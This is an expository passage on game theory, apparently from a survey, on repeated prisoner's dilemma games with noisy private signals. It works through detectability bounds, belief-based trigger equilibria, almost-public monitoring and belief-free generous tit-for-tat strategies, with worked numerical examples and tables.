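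χ² = (1−2ε)²/(ε(1−ε)),

which is 7.11 at ε = 0.1 and 0.167 at ε = 0.4. Raising the error rate from 10 to 40 per cent therefore cuts detectability by a factor of almost 43. The same quantity appears in the earlier sample-size formula, which one can rewrite as n = z²/(f²χ²).

Detectability enters the bound through the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Let w(y) be the score the player can expect from the next round onwards after signal y. Deviating changes the probabilities of the signals, so it lowers the expected future score by

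Σ(p(y) − p′(y))w(y) = Σp(y)L(y)(w(y) − w̄),

where w̄ is the average of w when the player does not deviate. Subtracting w̄ changes nothing because L averages to zero. The right-hand side is the covariance of L and w, and a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. The punishment for deviating is therefore at most √(χ² × variance of w). To be effective, it needs signals that respond to the player's action and a future that responds to the signals.

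In the running example with δ = 0.9, a player's future score must be about 0.05 lower after a bad signal than after a good one to deter a defection at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.4, it must be about 0.20 lower.

The bound also applies to rare cheating. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that detectability is always small for a player who seldom deviates. Someone who defects at random in 5 per cent of the rounds that call for cooperation has a detectability of only 0.018 at ε = 0.1, which is 1/400 of the figure for defecting every time. But the gain and the square root of detectability both fall by a factor of 20, so the two sides of the inequality shrink in proportion. An incentive strong enough to deter defection in every round therefore also deters occasional defection.

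To cover both public and private signals, Sugaya and Wolitzky imagine a "blind" game in which the players see no signals. A mediator receives every signal and privately tells each player what to do. This arrangement makes the best possible use of the available information, so a limit on incentives in the blind game also applies to any game in which the players receive the same signals themselves, however those signals are distributed among them.

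With δ = 0.9, the bound caps the two players' average score at 0.999 when ε = 0.1 and at 0.958 when ε = 0.4. With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.4, the cap falls to 0.68. Players may not be able to reach these caps. At ε = 0.1, the best of the four simple rules for public signals scored 0.917.

Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a near-converse for public signals. If detectability is much smaller than 1−δ, players can do little more than play each round as if it stood alone. If it is much larger, and no signal is too rare, a folk theorem holds. The theorems do not settle the wide range between these cases. For a prisoner's dilemma with g = ℓ = 1 and very short rounds, they calculate that an average score of 0.9 requires a ratio of detectability to 1−δ of at least 2, but their proof that players can reach that score needs a ratio of about 339. In *Repeated Games with Many Players* (2026), they extend this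 kind of comparison to large groups.

### Why patience counts only through its square root

All future rounds together have a weight of δ/(1−δ) relative to the current round. When δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, this weight grows elevenfold, from 9 to 99, but the strongest incentive possible under the bound grows only by a factor of √11, or about 3.3.

The same future payoffs have to deter defection in every round. If players made all of those payoffs depend on one round's signal, they could not use them to reward or punish conduct in the next. Incentives can be very strong in one round if they are weak in others, so Sugaya and Wolitzky bound the average incentive over the whole game.

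The proof adds up the variance that each round's signal contributes to the future score. By the Cauchy-Schwarz step, deterring a gain of g in one round requires that round's contribution to be at least ((1−δ)/δ)²g²/χ². Roughly 1/(1−δ) rounds matter, so the total is on the order of (1−δ)g²/χ². This variation has to come from the payoffs the player receives, so it can't exceed the payoff variance V. Hence g² is at most about χ²V/(1−δ), and taking the square root gives the bound.

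Wolitzky also explains this with a review strategy, which counts signals over a block of rounds before deciding whether to punish. The longest useful block has about 1/(1−δ) rounds, because players give little weight to a punishment that comes much later. At δ = 0.99 that is 100 rounds. With ε = 0.1, the number of bad signals from an honest player has a standard deviation of 3, and one extra bad signal pushes the count over the threshold at most 13 per cent of the time. At δ = 0.9999 the block has 10,000 rounds and the standard deviation is 30, so that maximum falls to 1.3 per cent. The punishment at the end of the block is a hundred times as large relative to the gain from one defection, but a single defection is a tenth as likely to trigger it, so the incentive is only ten times as strong.

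The bound depends on the total information in the signals, regardless of who receives them. If signals err only once in a billion, detectability is about a billion and the cap on the score is almost exactly 1. Yet when signals of that accuracy are private and independent, no strict equilibrium of the two-round game has cooperation in the first round.

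## Equilibria in which players track what their partner has probably seen

Under grim trigger, Ann ignores her first bad signal because she is certain that Bob cooperated. Sekiguchi's *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring* (1997) removed that certainty and obtained the first nearly efficient equilibrium for this game. Each player starts by choosing at random between grim trigger and permanent defection. Ann doesn't know which one Bob chose, so a bad signal is evidence about his choice. Theorists call such an equilibrium belief-based because a player's best action depends on what the partner has probably seen.

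Bhaskar and Obara (2000), in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring*, show that if Bob started with either grim trigger or permanent defection, Ann needs to track only μ, the probability that he will cooperate in the coming round. This is enough because at any later point he is either still cooperating under grim trigger or defecting for ever.

### One update

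Suppose that μ is 0.9, Ann cooperates, and the signals have independent errors with ε = 0.1. By Bayes' rule, her belief about the next round is

after a good signal: μ(1−ε)² / [μ(1−ε) + (1−μ)ε] = 0.729/0.82 = 0.89,

after a bad signal: με(1−ε) / [με + (1−μ)(1−ε)] = 0.081/0.18 = 0.45.

Each denominator is the probability of the signal Ann received. Each numerator is the joint probability that Bob cooperated, Ann received that signal, and Bob received a good signal about her. The last condition matters because Bob will stop cooperating if his own signal is wrong. Without it, Ann would get 0.99 and 0.5.

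Bob's possible error also limits her confidence. Even if she keeps receiving good signals, her belief settles at 0.8875, because there is always a 10 per cent chance that Bob misread her in the latest round and a small chance that he did so earlier.

The same possibility keeps bad signals informative late in the game. After a long run of good signals, Ann is almost sure that Bob started with grim trigger, so the initial randomisation no longer gives her a reason to suspect him. In a 2000 article that retraces the 1997 proof, Sekiguchi compares two explanations for a bad signal after such a run. Either Ann's signal is wrong, or Bob misread her one round earlier and has begun to defect. Each explanation needs exactly one error, so they are equally likely, and Bob is also defecting in every other possible history. The chance that he will defect next is therefore at least one half, and in the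 example it is 58 per cent. The players need to randomise only to make the first signal informative, because after that the risk of accidental punishment gives them enough reason to suspect a partner when they see a bad signal.

### The cut-off for punishing

Ann compares two ways of continuing. In the earlier notation, grim trigger gives her v if Bob is still cooperating and Y if he is already defecting, or μv + (1−μ)Y on average. Permanent defection gives her X or 0, or μX on average. The difference rises in a straight line with μ, so there is a single cut-off π above which she prefers grim trigger. When g = ℓ, the earlier formulas for v, X and Y give

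π = g(1 − δ(1−ε)²) / (δ(1−2ε)).

With g = 5/14, ε = 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.5, π is 0.53. Ann's belief that Bob will cooperate is 0.89 after a good signal and 0.45 after a bad one, so she cooperates only after the good signal, when her belief is above π. Once she has defected, Bob has probably noticed, so her belief drops to 0.10 or lower whichever signal she sees, and she keeps defecting.

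Each player must be indifferent between the two strategies at the start, or neither would randomise. The probability of starting with grim trigger must therefore equal π, which is 0.53 here, not 0.9. Starting from 0.53, one good signal raises Ann's belief to 0.82 and one bad signal lowers it to 0.10.

Bhaskar and Obara prove that this is an equilibrium whenever π lies between one half and the ceiling, as long as errors are not too common. In the running example, any cut-off between 0.42 and 0.8875 works. The lower limit is Ann's belief when a bad signal follows a long run of good ones.

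### Why patience causes trouble

The cut-off falls as players become more patient. At δ = 0.9 it is 0.13, so Ann would rather stay with grim trigger than defect for ever even if Bob is 86 per cent likely to be defecting already. The small chance of long cooperation is worth more to her than the payoff she would probably lose by cooperating while Bob defects.

The threat then fails. If the players choose grim trigger at the start with probability 0.13, two good signals raise Ann's belief to 0.82. A bad signal in the third round lowers it to 0.30, which is still well above the cut-off, so she does not punish.

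To fix this, Sekiguchi used a device that Glenn Ellison had introduced in 1994. The players divide the relationship into several separate games and play them in turn. With nine games, rounds 1, 10, 19 and so on form one game, rounds 2, 11, 20 and so on form another, and what happens in one game doesn't affect the others. The next round of any game is nine rounds away, so its weight is 0.9⁹, or 0.387, and each game works as if the players were less patient than they are.

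| Number of interleaved games | Effective discount factor | Cut-off π | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.13 | no equilibrium of this kind |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 7 | 0.478 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.430 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.349 | 0.92 | no equilibrium of this kind |

With ten games, the cut-off is above the ceiling, so even a player who has seen only good signals would want to defect. With nine games, the players get 0.68, about the same as two mechanical tit-for-tat players, but here neither player can gain by deviating.

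A shared lottery does somewhat better. After each round, the players use it to decide whether to continue the current game or start over and randomise again. The lottery carries no information about anyone's conduct, but a restart ends mistaken punishments for both players at the same time. In the example, they should restart after about 60 per cent of rounds, which can bring the score close to 0.80. At an error rate of 0.01, the score reaches about 0.98 with the same method.

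### What the theorems cover

The 1997 result required small errors, patient players and a restriction on the payoffs. It needed the restriction because the proof established the best action only for a player who was nearly sure of the partner's strategy. The cut-off argument also handles the middle range of beliefs, so Bhaskar and Obara could cover every two-player prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation is the efficient symmetric outcome. With a shared lottery, any δ above g/(1+g) is enough for scores close to 1 when errors are rare. Without a lottery, δ must also be close to 1, because the number of interleaved games has to be a whole number and the effective discount factor might otherwise miss the range that works.

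These theorems hold as the noise shrinks towards zero. A standard folk theorem keeps the signals fixed and makes the players more patient, which is a stronger result. In the running example, where one signal in ten is wrong, the construction yields at most 0.80 however patient the players are.

Bhaskar and Obara also obtain unequal payoffs. Ann defects while Bob cooperates with high probability, until a shared lottery ends this phase. Ann then starts grim trigger if her last signal about Bob was good and defects forever if it was bad, which rewards Bob for cooperating while she defected. With g = ℓ = 5/14 and very rare errors, Ann's score can approach 1.26 while Bob's approaches 0. When a shared lottery is available, this construction yields a folk theorem for games in which g is at least ℓ or the two players' errors are sufficiently positively correlated.

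In larger groups, it can be unclear when a player should punish. If Ann suspects that Bob has started to defect while Carol is still cooperating, she may prefer to keep cooperating so that Carol does not defect too. Obara (1999) addressed this problem in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Private Monitoring* by using the harshest trigger available, under which a player defects forever after a bad signal about anyone. He also assumed that the probability of a set of signals depends only on how many errors it contains, so two false signals reaching Ann are as likely as one reaching Ann and one reaching Carol. A bad signal therefore makes Ann expect that others have seen one too, and that defection is about to spread whatever she does.

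Bhaskar and Obara later needed only a weaker assumption, that after a bad signal the probability that nobody has switched to defection stays below a fixed bound less than one, however rare errors become. Independent errors of equal probability meet this condition in groups of three or more players.

Players must be more patient when the network is sparser. Sekiguchi considers traders in a circle, each of whom receives goods from one neighbour and supplies the other. If a trader cheats, only the customer can notice, and the punishment must pass from trader to trader until it reaches the cheat's supplier. With n traders this takes n−1 rounds, so the construction requires δⁿ⁻¹ to exceed g/(1+g). At g = 5/14 and δ = 0.9, the circle can have at most 13 members, even if errors are extremely rare.

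### When signals are correlated

A small correlation between the players' errors removes the need to randomise. If both players start with grim trigger for certain and the errors are independent, Ann's belief after a bad first signal is 0.9. The cut-off would have to be above this belief and below the ceiling of 0.8875, which is impossible. At an error rate of 0.1, Bhaskar and Obara's condition for plain grim trigger to be an equilibrium requires a correlation of just over 0.012. At that correlation, the cut-off must lie in a tiny interval near 0.89, which requires a very particular discount factor. With a correlation of 0.5, any cut-off from 0.45 to 0.94 works. The two-round game between Ann and Bob needed a correlation of 0.72 because its payoffs fixed the cut-off at 1/4.

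Mailath and Morris asked which equilibria for public signals survive when signals are private but almost public, meaning that each player's signal almost always matches the other's. Their positive result concerns strategies with bounded recall, in which a player's action depends only on the last L signals. If signals match closely enough, a player can be nearly certain that the partner saw the same last L signals and will act on them in the same way. Any strict public equilibrium with bounded recall therefore survives.

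Grim trigger does not have bounded recall, since one bad signal matters forever. Suppose two business partners see a result that is good with probability p if both work, q if only one works and r if neither does. Ann sees a bad result, stops working, and then sees a long run of good ones. At first she is almost certain that Bob saw the bad result too. But if q is greater than r, each good result makes it more likely that Bob is still working alone, and eventually she would do better to start working again. Grim trigger is then not an equilibrium, however closely the partners' signals match. If q is less than r, the good results strengthen her belief that both have stopped, and grim trigger remains an equilibrium. Even then, it can fail if Ann can tell two kinds of good result apart and one of them suggests that Bob is working.

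A more lenient trigger can be even more fragile. In a 2005 working-paper version of their article, Mailath and Morris examine players who defect for ever only after a second bad signal. Suppose that when Ann sees a good signal, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that Bob saw a bad one. After Ann has seen about a thousand good signals, Bob is as likely to have seen one bad signal as none. If Ann now sees her first bad signal, Bob has almost certainly seen one too, and it may well be his second. The strategy requires her to keep cooperating, but after a long enough run of good signals she would rather defect.

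The general theorem covers finite-state equilibria in which some sequence of signals can keep two players in different states indefinitely. If private signals are varied enough, no strict equilibrium of this type remains an equilibrium, however close the monitoring is to public. The theorem applies even to some very mild punishments, such as the earlier rule under which both players defect for one round after any bad signal and then start again. In an unbroken run of bad signals, which rounds are punishments depends on when the run began, so two players who disagree about one early signal can alternate out of phase for as long as the run lasts.

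In *Recall and private monitoring*, Phelan and Skrzypacz (2015) found a similar limit without assuming that signals are almost public. A strategy with D states can be a strict equilibrium only if behaviour depends on the last D−1 rounds alone, provided that play can move from any combination of the players' states to any other in some fixed number of rounds. The theorem doesn't cover grim trigger, because a player who has started to defect never goes back to cooperating.

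Mailath and Morris cite work by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota in which, for some versions of the prisoner's dilemma, restricting players to symmetric strategies with short memories (bounded recall) eliminates most of the equilibrium payoffs. When Mailath and Morris wrote, no one knew how much the restriction reduces the set of equilibrium payoffs in general.

### Checking strategies by computer

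A player's beliefs are easy to track when the partner has only two possible ways of continuing. For cases with more, Joe and colleagues used software for partially observable Markov decision problems (POMDPs), in which a single decision-maker faces a hidden state that changes over time and gives off noisy signals. A typical example is a robot that has to work out its position from poor sensors.

The method, which Kandori and Obara had proposed, treats the partner's internal state as the hidden state in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). Suppose Bob follows a finite automaton, a rule with a fixed number of internal states, each of which specifies an action and the next state after each signal. Ann can't see which state he is in, but she knows how her actions affect his signals and therefore his next state. Finding her best reply means solving the POMDP. The program does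 this and checks whether Bob's own automaton is among the best replies. If it is, two players who both use it are in equilibrium.

Joe and colleagues applied this to every automaton with up to three states. Three states can be filled in 5,832 ways, because each state has two possible actions and three possible successors after each of two signals. They assumed that each player usually sees the other's action correctly. Only eleven distinct automata were equilibria over a reasonably wide range of error probabilities, and only one of these did better than grim trigger.

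In two-period mutual punishment, a player cooperates until she sees a bad signal, then defects until she sees two bad signals in a row, and then cooperates again. Bad signals during the punishment suggest that her partner is punishing too and that both will return to cooperation together. Suppose Ann misreads Bob once and no further errors occur. She defects alone for one round, Bob sees it and joins her, they defect together for two rounds, and both resume cooperation. A version that returns to cooperation after one bad signal recovers a round sooner, but it was too forgiving to be an equilibrium with the payoffs and errors in the study. Against someone who always defects, a player using two-period punishment cooperates in about one round in three.

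If two players followed this rule mechanically in the running example, they would score 0.68, compared with 0.40 for grim trigger. The rule also stays within the memory limit, since it has three states and a player's moves and signals in the last two rounds determine the next action. But both players start in a known state, so the impossibility result still applies if the errors are exactly independent.

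*Beliefs and Private Monitoring* (Phelan and Skrzypacz, 2012) also allows for random starting states. For any finite automaton, it gives necessary and sufficient conditions for some distribution of starting states to make the automaton an equilibrium. The initial randomisation in the trigger equilibrium can therefore be checked systematically.

### How finely tuned the equilibria are

To use the belief-based trigger, each player has to know the error rate, the discount factor and the partner's probability of starting with grim trigger. If that probability were slightly above π, a player would strictly prefer starting with grim trigger to randomising. The number of interleaved games also has to suit the players' patience. Nine games work at δ = 0.9, but at δ = 0.95 they give an effective discount factor of 0.63, which is too high.

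Interleaving is also poorly suited to relationships of moderate length. At δ = 0.9, a pair has only a 39 per cent chance of reaching round ten, when the first of the nine games has its second round. Most pairs would separate before either player could punish anything, yet both would have to keep a separate record for each game. The score of 0.68 comes largely from the 79 per cent chance that a player cooperates in the opening round of each game.

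The initial randomisation need not be deliberate. Bhaskar and Obara report a result of Bhaskar's for players whose payoffs vary slightly at random, with each player seeing only their own. The first-round variation then determines whether a player starts by cooperating or defecting, and the same pattern of behaviour becomes a strict equilibrium. Mailath and Morris are more doubtful about equilibria that need players to randomise differently after histories that leave them facing the same payoffs. They cite work suggesting that such equilibria often do not survive this kind of payoff variation.

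For almost-public signals, the histories that break an equilibrium are usually very unlikely, such as a thousand good signals followed by a bad one. In the 2005 version, Mailath and Morris observe that changing the strategy only after those histories seems to require further changes, because the partner must allow for each one, until little of the original strategy remains. Mailath and Morris (1999) announced a folk theorem for signals that are both almost public and almost perfect in *Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring*. In 2006 they acknowledged that the strategies in the published proof lacked the bounded recall they had claimed, and they replaced the result with a weaker theorem.

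## Belief-free equilibria and the arithmetic of generous tit-for-tat

The belief-based trigger requires each player to keep estimating what the partner has probably seen. Players can avoid this work if each behaves so that the other always does equally well by cooperating and by defecting. If Bob plays this way, Ann doesn't need to estimate what he has seen, because both actions are equally good for her whatever it was. She can therefore cooperate less often after a bad signal without lowering her own payoff, and if she chooses the right probabilities, Bob is indifferent too. Theorists call this a belief-free equilibrium.

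Two articles in the same 2002 issue of the *Journal of Economic Theory* established the approach. Piccione (2002), in *The Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, proved a partial folk theorem for almost perfect signals. The other article, first circulated as Ely and Välimäki's working paper *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1999), proved a full folk theorem for players who are patient enough and whose signals are accurate enough. Its result holds even if the errors are independent, the case in which grim trigger fails.

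### How strongly to retaliate

The simplest belief-free strategy is a form of generous tit-for-tat. Bob cooperates with one probability after a good signal and with a lower probability after a bad one. The difference between these probabilities is his retaliation intensity, k. When g = ℓ, a short calculation gives the k that makes Ann indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

If Ann cooperates instead of defecting, she gives up g in the current round, whatever Bob is doing. Her cooperation raises the probability that Bob sees a good signal from ε to 1−ε, an increase of 1−2ε. That in turn raises the probability that he cooperates in the next round by (1−2ε)k. His cooperation is worth 1+g to her, and she discounts it by δ because it comes a round later. There are no further effects to count, since Bob's move in the round after that will depend on a new signal. Ann is therefore indifferent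 when

g = δ(1−2ε)k(1+g), and so k = g/[δ(1−2ε)(1+g)].

With g = 5/14, δ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, k is 0.366. The most cooperative strategy with this intensity is to cooperate in the first round, after every good signal, and after about 63 per cent of bad ones. Kayaba, Matsushima and Toyama (2019) state the general result in *Accuracy and Retaliation in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* that two players who both use a generous tit-for-tat strategy are in equilibrium if and only if its intensity equals k and k is at most 1.

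Bob is certain to cooperate in the first round, so a bad signal after that round must be false. Ann still defects 37 per cent of the time when she sees one. Matsushima's 1991 theorem ruled out behaviour of this kind.

The calculation uses the error rate of Bob's signal but not its correlation with Ann's. The strategy therefore works equally well with independent errors, correlated errors or public signals, whereas the belief-based trigger needs different probabilities in each case. The strategy does depend on the discount factor δ, so players who tune it to one value are no longer exactly indifferent at another. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, by Cavounidis and Takahashi, considers strategies that must remain optimal at every sufficiently high discount factor. In the prisoner's dilemma with independent private signals, players who meet that requirement defect in every round.

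### What the players earn

Since every strategy gives Ann the same score against Bob, we can use the one that makes the arithmetic easiest, which is to cooperate in every round. Bob cooperates in the first round. In each later round he defects only if he misread her and then retaliates, which has probability εk, and each defection costs her 1+g. Her score is

1 − δ(1+g)εk = 1 − gε/(1−2ε) = 0.955.

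If she had defected in every round, Bob would have cooperated in 67 per cent of the rounds after the first, and her score would again have been 0.955. She is therefore indifferent between strategies, and critics ask why anyone would keep to one when all the alternatives give the same score.

The score compares well with the earlier results. Grim trigger earns 0.369 when both players see both signals, and the belief-based trigger earns 0.68 with nine interleaved games or about 0.80 with a shared lottery. The best public rule in the earlier table, which punished only after two bad signals in one round, scored 0.917. Players could raise that to exactly 0.955 by using a lottery to punish only about 52 per cent of such rounds. So at this error rate, two people with private signals and no lottery can do as well as two who share their signals and a lottery.

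Generous tit-for-tat also stops the feuds that ruin ordinary tit-for-tat. A false bad signal raises Ann's probability of defecting in the next round by 0.366. This raises Bob's probability of defecting in the round after that by 0.107, and then Ann's by 0.031. Each step multiplies the effect by (1−2ε)k, or 0.29, compared with 0.8 for ordinary tit-for-tat. In the long run, two generous players cooperate in about 95 per cent of rounds, while two ordinary tit-for-tat players cooperate in 50 per cent.

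The remaining loss of 0.045 equals g/(R−1), the expected loss from mistaken penalties calculated earlier, where R is the likelihood ratio of a bad signal. Greater patience does not reduce it, because δ cancels out of the formula. At δ = 0.99 the required intensity falls from 0.366 to 0.332, but the score is still 0.955. According to *Repeated multimarket contact with observation errors* (Iwasaki, Sekiguchi and colleagues, 2016), 0.955 is also the highest average payoff that any belief-free equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma can reach. Two players who use only such equilibria can therefore approach full cooperation if their signals improve, but not through patience alone.

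### Why noisier signals require harsher retaliation

It may seem natural to be more forgiving when signals are less reliable. In this equilibrium the players must do the opposite.

| Error rate ε | Required intensity k | Cooperation after a bad signal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.292 | 71% | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.366 | 63% | 0.955 |
| 0.2 | 0.487 | 51% | 0.881 |
| 0.3 | 0.731 | 27% | 0.732 |
| 0.354 | 1 | 0% | 0.568 |
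| 0.4 | 1.46 | no equilibrium of this kind | – |

When Ann defects, she raises the chance of a bad signal by 1−2ε. This is 0.8 at ε = 0.1 but only 0.4 at ε = 0.3, so Bob has to react twice as strongly to each signal to keep her indifferent. Ann then faces more mistaken signals and a harsher response to each. Kayaba and colleagues mainly predict that players will retaliate more strongly when signals are less accurate, but the people in their experiment did not.

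At an error rate of about 0.354, k reaches 1, so ordinary tit-for-tat is an equilibrium at exactly that error rate. At higher error rates, even retaliating after every bad signal is too weak a punishment. For example, at ε = 0.4 Ann's future score would have to be 0.198 lower after Bob sees a bad signal, but one round of retaliation can lower it by at most (1−δ)(1+g), or 0.136.

For a given error rate, the condition k ≤ 1 sets a minimum discount factor of g/[(1+g)(1−2ε)]. The minimum is 0.33 at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.26 under perfect monitoring. If the error rate is above 0.368, the minimum exceeds 1, and players cannot use this equilibrium, however patient they are.

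### Earlier work on generosity, and equaliser strategies

Biologists and political scientists had arrived at much the same strategy by asking how generous a player can be without being exploited. Per Molander's *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (1985) proposed mixing tit-for-tat with unconditional cooperation, which lets two players recover from errors while still discouraging exploitation.

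In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund simulated populations in which players made mistakes and more successful strategies spread. Tit-for-tat helped cooperation get started among defectors, but a more generous strategy then replaced it. For very rare errors and very patient players, they set the probability of cooperating after a defection at the smaller of 1 − g/(1+ℓ) and 1/(1+g). With the payoffs Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments, this probability is one third.

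When g = ℓ, the two expressions are equal, and in the running example both give 0.737. The corresponding intensity is 0.263, the value k approaches as ε falls to 0 and δ rises to 1. If Bob retaliates less intensely than this, Ann does best by always defecting, and if he retaliates more intensely, she does best by always cooperating. The expressions agree because Nowak and Sigmund wanted the greatest generosity that would not invite defection, which is the level at which Ann is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

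In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson found that in an endless prisoner's dilemma without discounting or errors, a player who remembers only the last round can fix the opponent's long-run average payoff, whatever the opponent does. Game theorists call strategies that do this equaliser strategies. They belong to a larger family, the zero-determinant strategies, which let a player impose a linear relation between the two players' payoffs. Ichinose and Masuda (2017), in *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, studied these strategies in games with a discount factor.

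Generous tit-for-tat with the right intensity is an equaliser strategy, meaning that Ann's score against Bob is the same however she plays. Bob can also choose that score, because the condition fixes only the difference between his two probabilities of cooperating. He could equally well cooperate 80 per cent of the time after a good signal and 43 per cent after a bad one. By moving both probabilities and his first-round choice up or down together, he can set Ann's score anywhere from 0.045 to 0.955. If Ann and Bob both use equalisers, neither can improve their own score by playing differently, so they are in equilibrium.

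### A version with two states

Ann gives up g by cooperating if Bob cooperates in the same round, and ℓ if he defects. When g and ℓ differ, Bob can't match both amounts by responding only to his last signal. He must also take account of his own last action, which Ann didn't observe directly but which determined how much she gave up by cooperating.

Ely and Välimäki's strategy does this with two states. In the reward state, Bob cooperates. After a bad signal he moves to the punishment state with probability a, and otherwise he stays where he is. In the punishment state he defects, and after a good signal he returns to the reward state with probability b. Let Δ be the difference between Ann's score when Bob is in the reward state and her score when he is in the punishment state. She is indifferent in both states if

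(1−δ)g = δ(1−2ε)aΔ and (1−δ)ℓ = δ(1−2ε)bΔ.

Her score is 1 − gε/(1−2ε) if Bob starts in the reward state and ℓε/(1−2ε) if he starts in the punishment state, so Δ = 1 − ε(g+ℓ)/(1−2ε). Bob can choose suitable probabilities whenever neither has to exceed 1, a condition that Iwasaki and colleagues write as

δ[1−2ε − ε(g+ℓ) + max(g, ℓ)] ≥ max(g, ℓ).

When g = ℓ, this gives the same minimum discount factor as generous tit-for-tat. A player who punishes for longer therefore cannot make the equilibrium work with noisier signals.

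In the running example, Δ is 0.911 and both a and b are 0.054. Bob overlooks about 95 per cent of bad signals, but once he starts punishing, he continues for about 20 rounds on average, even if Ann cooperates throughout. A generous tit-for-tat player retaliates far more often but decides afresh each round. Each player scores 0.955 whichever of the two strategies the pair uses, but the long-run behaviour is very different. The two-state players drift towards cooperating half the time, as tit-for-tat players do, but they take about 63 rounds to get halfway there, and hardly any games last that long at δ = 0.9.

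### The general theory

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004) generalized the idea in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*. A pair of strategies is belief-free if, after every possible pair of histories, each player's plan for the rest of the game is a best reply to the plan the partner will actually follow. Ann would then have no reason to change her plan even if she knew everything Bob had done and seen. Constant defection trivially meets this condition, but Sekiguchi's trigger equilibrium does not, because Ann would want to cooperate after a bad signal if she learned that Bob had seen a good one and was still following grim trigger.

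Ely and colleagues describe these equilibria by the set of actions that are optimal for each player in each round, regardless of the partner's history. They call the two players' sets the regime. Under generous tit-for-tat, both actions are optimal for both players in every round, while under constant defection only defection is optimal. The regime can change from round to round, according to a timetable or a public lottery, which allows unequal payoffs.

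Suppose that errors in the running game are extremely rare and the players are very patient. Ann could cooperate while Bob defects in about 74 per cent of rounds. In another 19 per cent, Ann would have to cooperate while Bob could choose either action, and in the remaining 7 per cent both could choose either action. With suitable rewards and punishments, Bob's score can then approach 1.26 while Ann's approaches 0. Bhaskar and Obara obtained the same extreme payoffs with belief-based strategies.

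Strategies from different belief-free equilibria can be combined if the equilibria have the same sequence of regimes. If Ann and Bob play one such equilibrium and Carol and Dan play another, Ann's strategy and Dan's also form an equilibrium. The possible payoffs therefore form a rectangle, with one interval for each player. In the running example, when both actions are always optimal, the rectangle is a square, with each score ranging from 0.045 to 0.955. Each player's strategy determines the other's score.

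Ely and colleagues also show that, with a fixed lottery over regimes, players can reach every payoff in the rectangle by using two-state machines, where one state gives the partner the highest value in the interval and the other gives the lowest. More accurate signals never shrink the set of payoffs that very patient players can reach in this way. This is not true of all strategies, because extra noise can sometimes make a player more willing to punish in the two-round game.

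### Why the prisoner's dilemma is unusual

Bob's available actions limit how much he can reward or punish Ann without regard to her beliefs. As noise vanishes, the most he can give her while leaving her indifferent among a set of actions is the highest payoff he can guarantee her whichever of them she chooses. The least he can hold her to is the lowest payoff he can prevent her from exceeding, even if she chooses an action outside that set.

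The prisoner's dilemma is well suited to belief-free equilibria. If Bob cooperates, Ann gets at least 1, and if he defects, she gets at most 0, so he can move her score anywhere from 0 to 1. Most games have no such pair of actions, and Ely and colleagues find that belief-free equilibria generally do not yield a folk theorem for them, even with almost perfect signals.

In one of their examples, the stag hunt, two hunters get 4 each if they both hunt a stag and 2 each if they both hunt something smaller. If they choose differently, the one who hunts the stag gets 0 and the other gets 3. Belief-free equilibria include the efficient outcome, in which both get 4. A folk theorem would also allow one hunter to get 2 while the other gets 3.5, but with belief-free strategies, the second hunter can get no more than 3 when the first gets 2.

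Another example fails more completely. Its payoffs, with the row player's first, are these:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Bottom | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, both players randomise and each gets 0.2 on average. They could average 0.5 each if the row player always played Top and the column player alternated between Left and Right. Yet every belief-free equilibrium of the repeated game gives each player exactly 0.2, however patient the players are and accurate their signals.

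### Allowing some beliefs to matter

In *Weakly Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, Kandori (2008) slightly relaxed the definition of a belief-free equilibrium. In the weak version, a player's plan must be optimal whatever the partner has done and seen up to and including the partner's latest action, but the player may still need to estimate the partner's latest signal. Estimating that signal is much easier than tracking a whole history, and it lets players use correlations between their signals.

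Kandori's example is a prisoner's dilemma with g = 1/2 and ℓ = 1/6 in which the players tend to receive opposite signals. If both cooperate, exactly one sees a bad signal two thirds of the time, and they never both see one. If only one player defects, the defector most likely sees a good signal and the other player a bad one.

The players follow ordinary tit-for-tat, cooperating after a good signal and defecting after a bad one. Whatever they did in the last round, a player who sees a good signal infers that the partner saw a bad one with probability at least one half. A player who sees a bad signal infers that the partner saw a good one with probability at least two thirds. When δ is at least about 0.99, each player would rather cooperate if the partner is about to defect, and defect if the partner is about to cooperate. Given these probabilities, both players strictly prefer to follow tit-for-tat.

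If one player starts by cooperating and the other by defecting, they score about 0.63 and 0.64 at δ = 0.99, or 1.27 together. Kandori shows that no belief-free equilibrium of the same game can give them more than 1.14 together. The difference comes from who gains when someone is punished. In the two-state equilibrium, Bob does not benefit when he punishes Ann, so the punishment lowers their total payoff. In Kandori's example, the players often take turns defecting, and part of what one loses goes to the other, much like the fines that players can use when signals are public.

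Because the incentives are strict, the same strategy still works if the payoffs, discount factor or signal probabilities change a little. But it needs correlated signals, because with independent errors the players could not strictly prefer to respond to what they see.

### An extra way to punish

*Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors* (Shigenaka, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2016) instead changes the game itself, adding a third action that gives a player the same payoff as cooperating but gives the partner α less. Nobody would choose this action in a single round, because defecting yields a higher payoff. In the repeated game, it lets a player punish the partner without reducing their own payoff.

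There are now three signals, one for each action. The correct one appears with probability 1−2ε and each of the others with probability ε. Players normally cooperate, and after a signal of defection they use the third action for one round. A player who defects gains g and raises the chance of that signal from ε to 1−2ε, so the strategy is an equilibrium if and only if

α ≥ g/[δ(1−3ε)].

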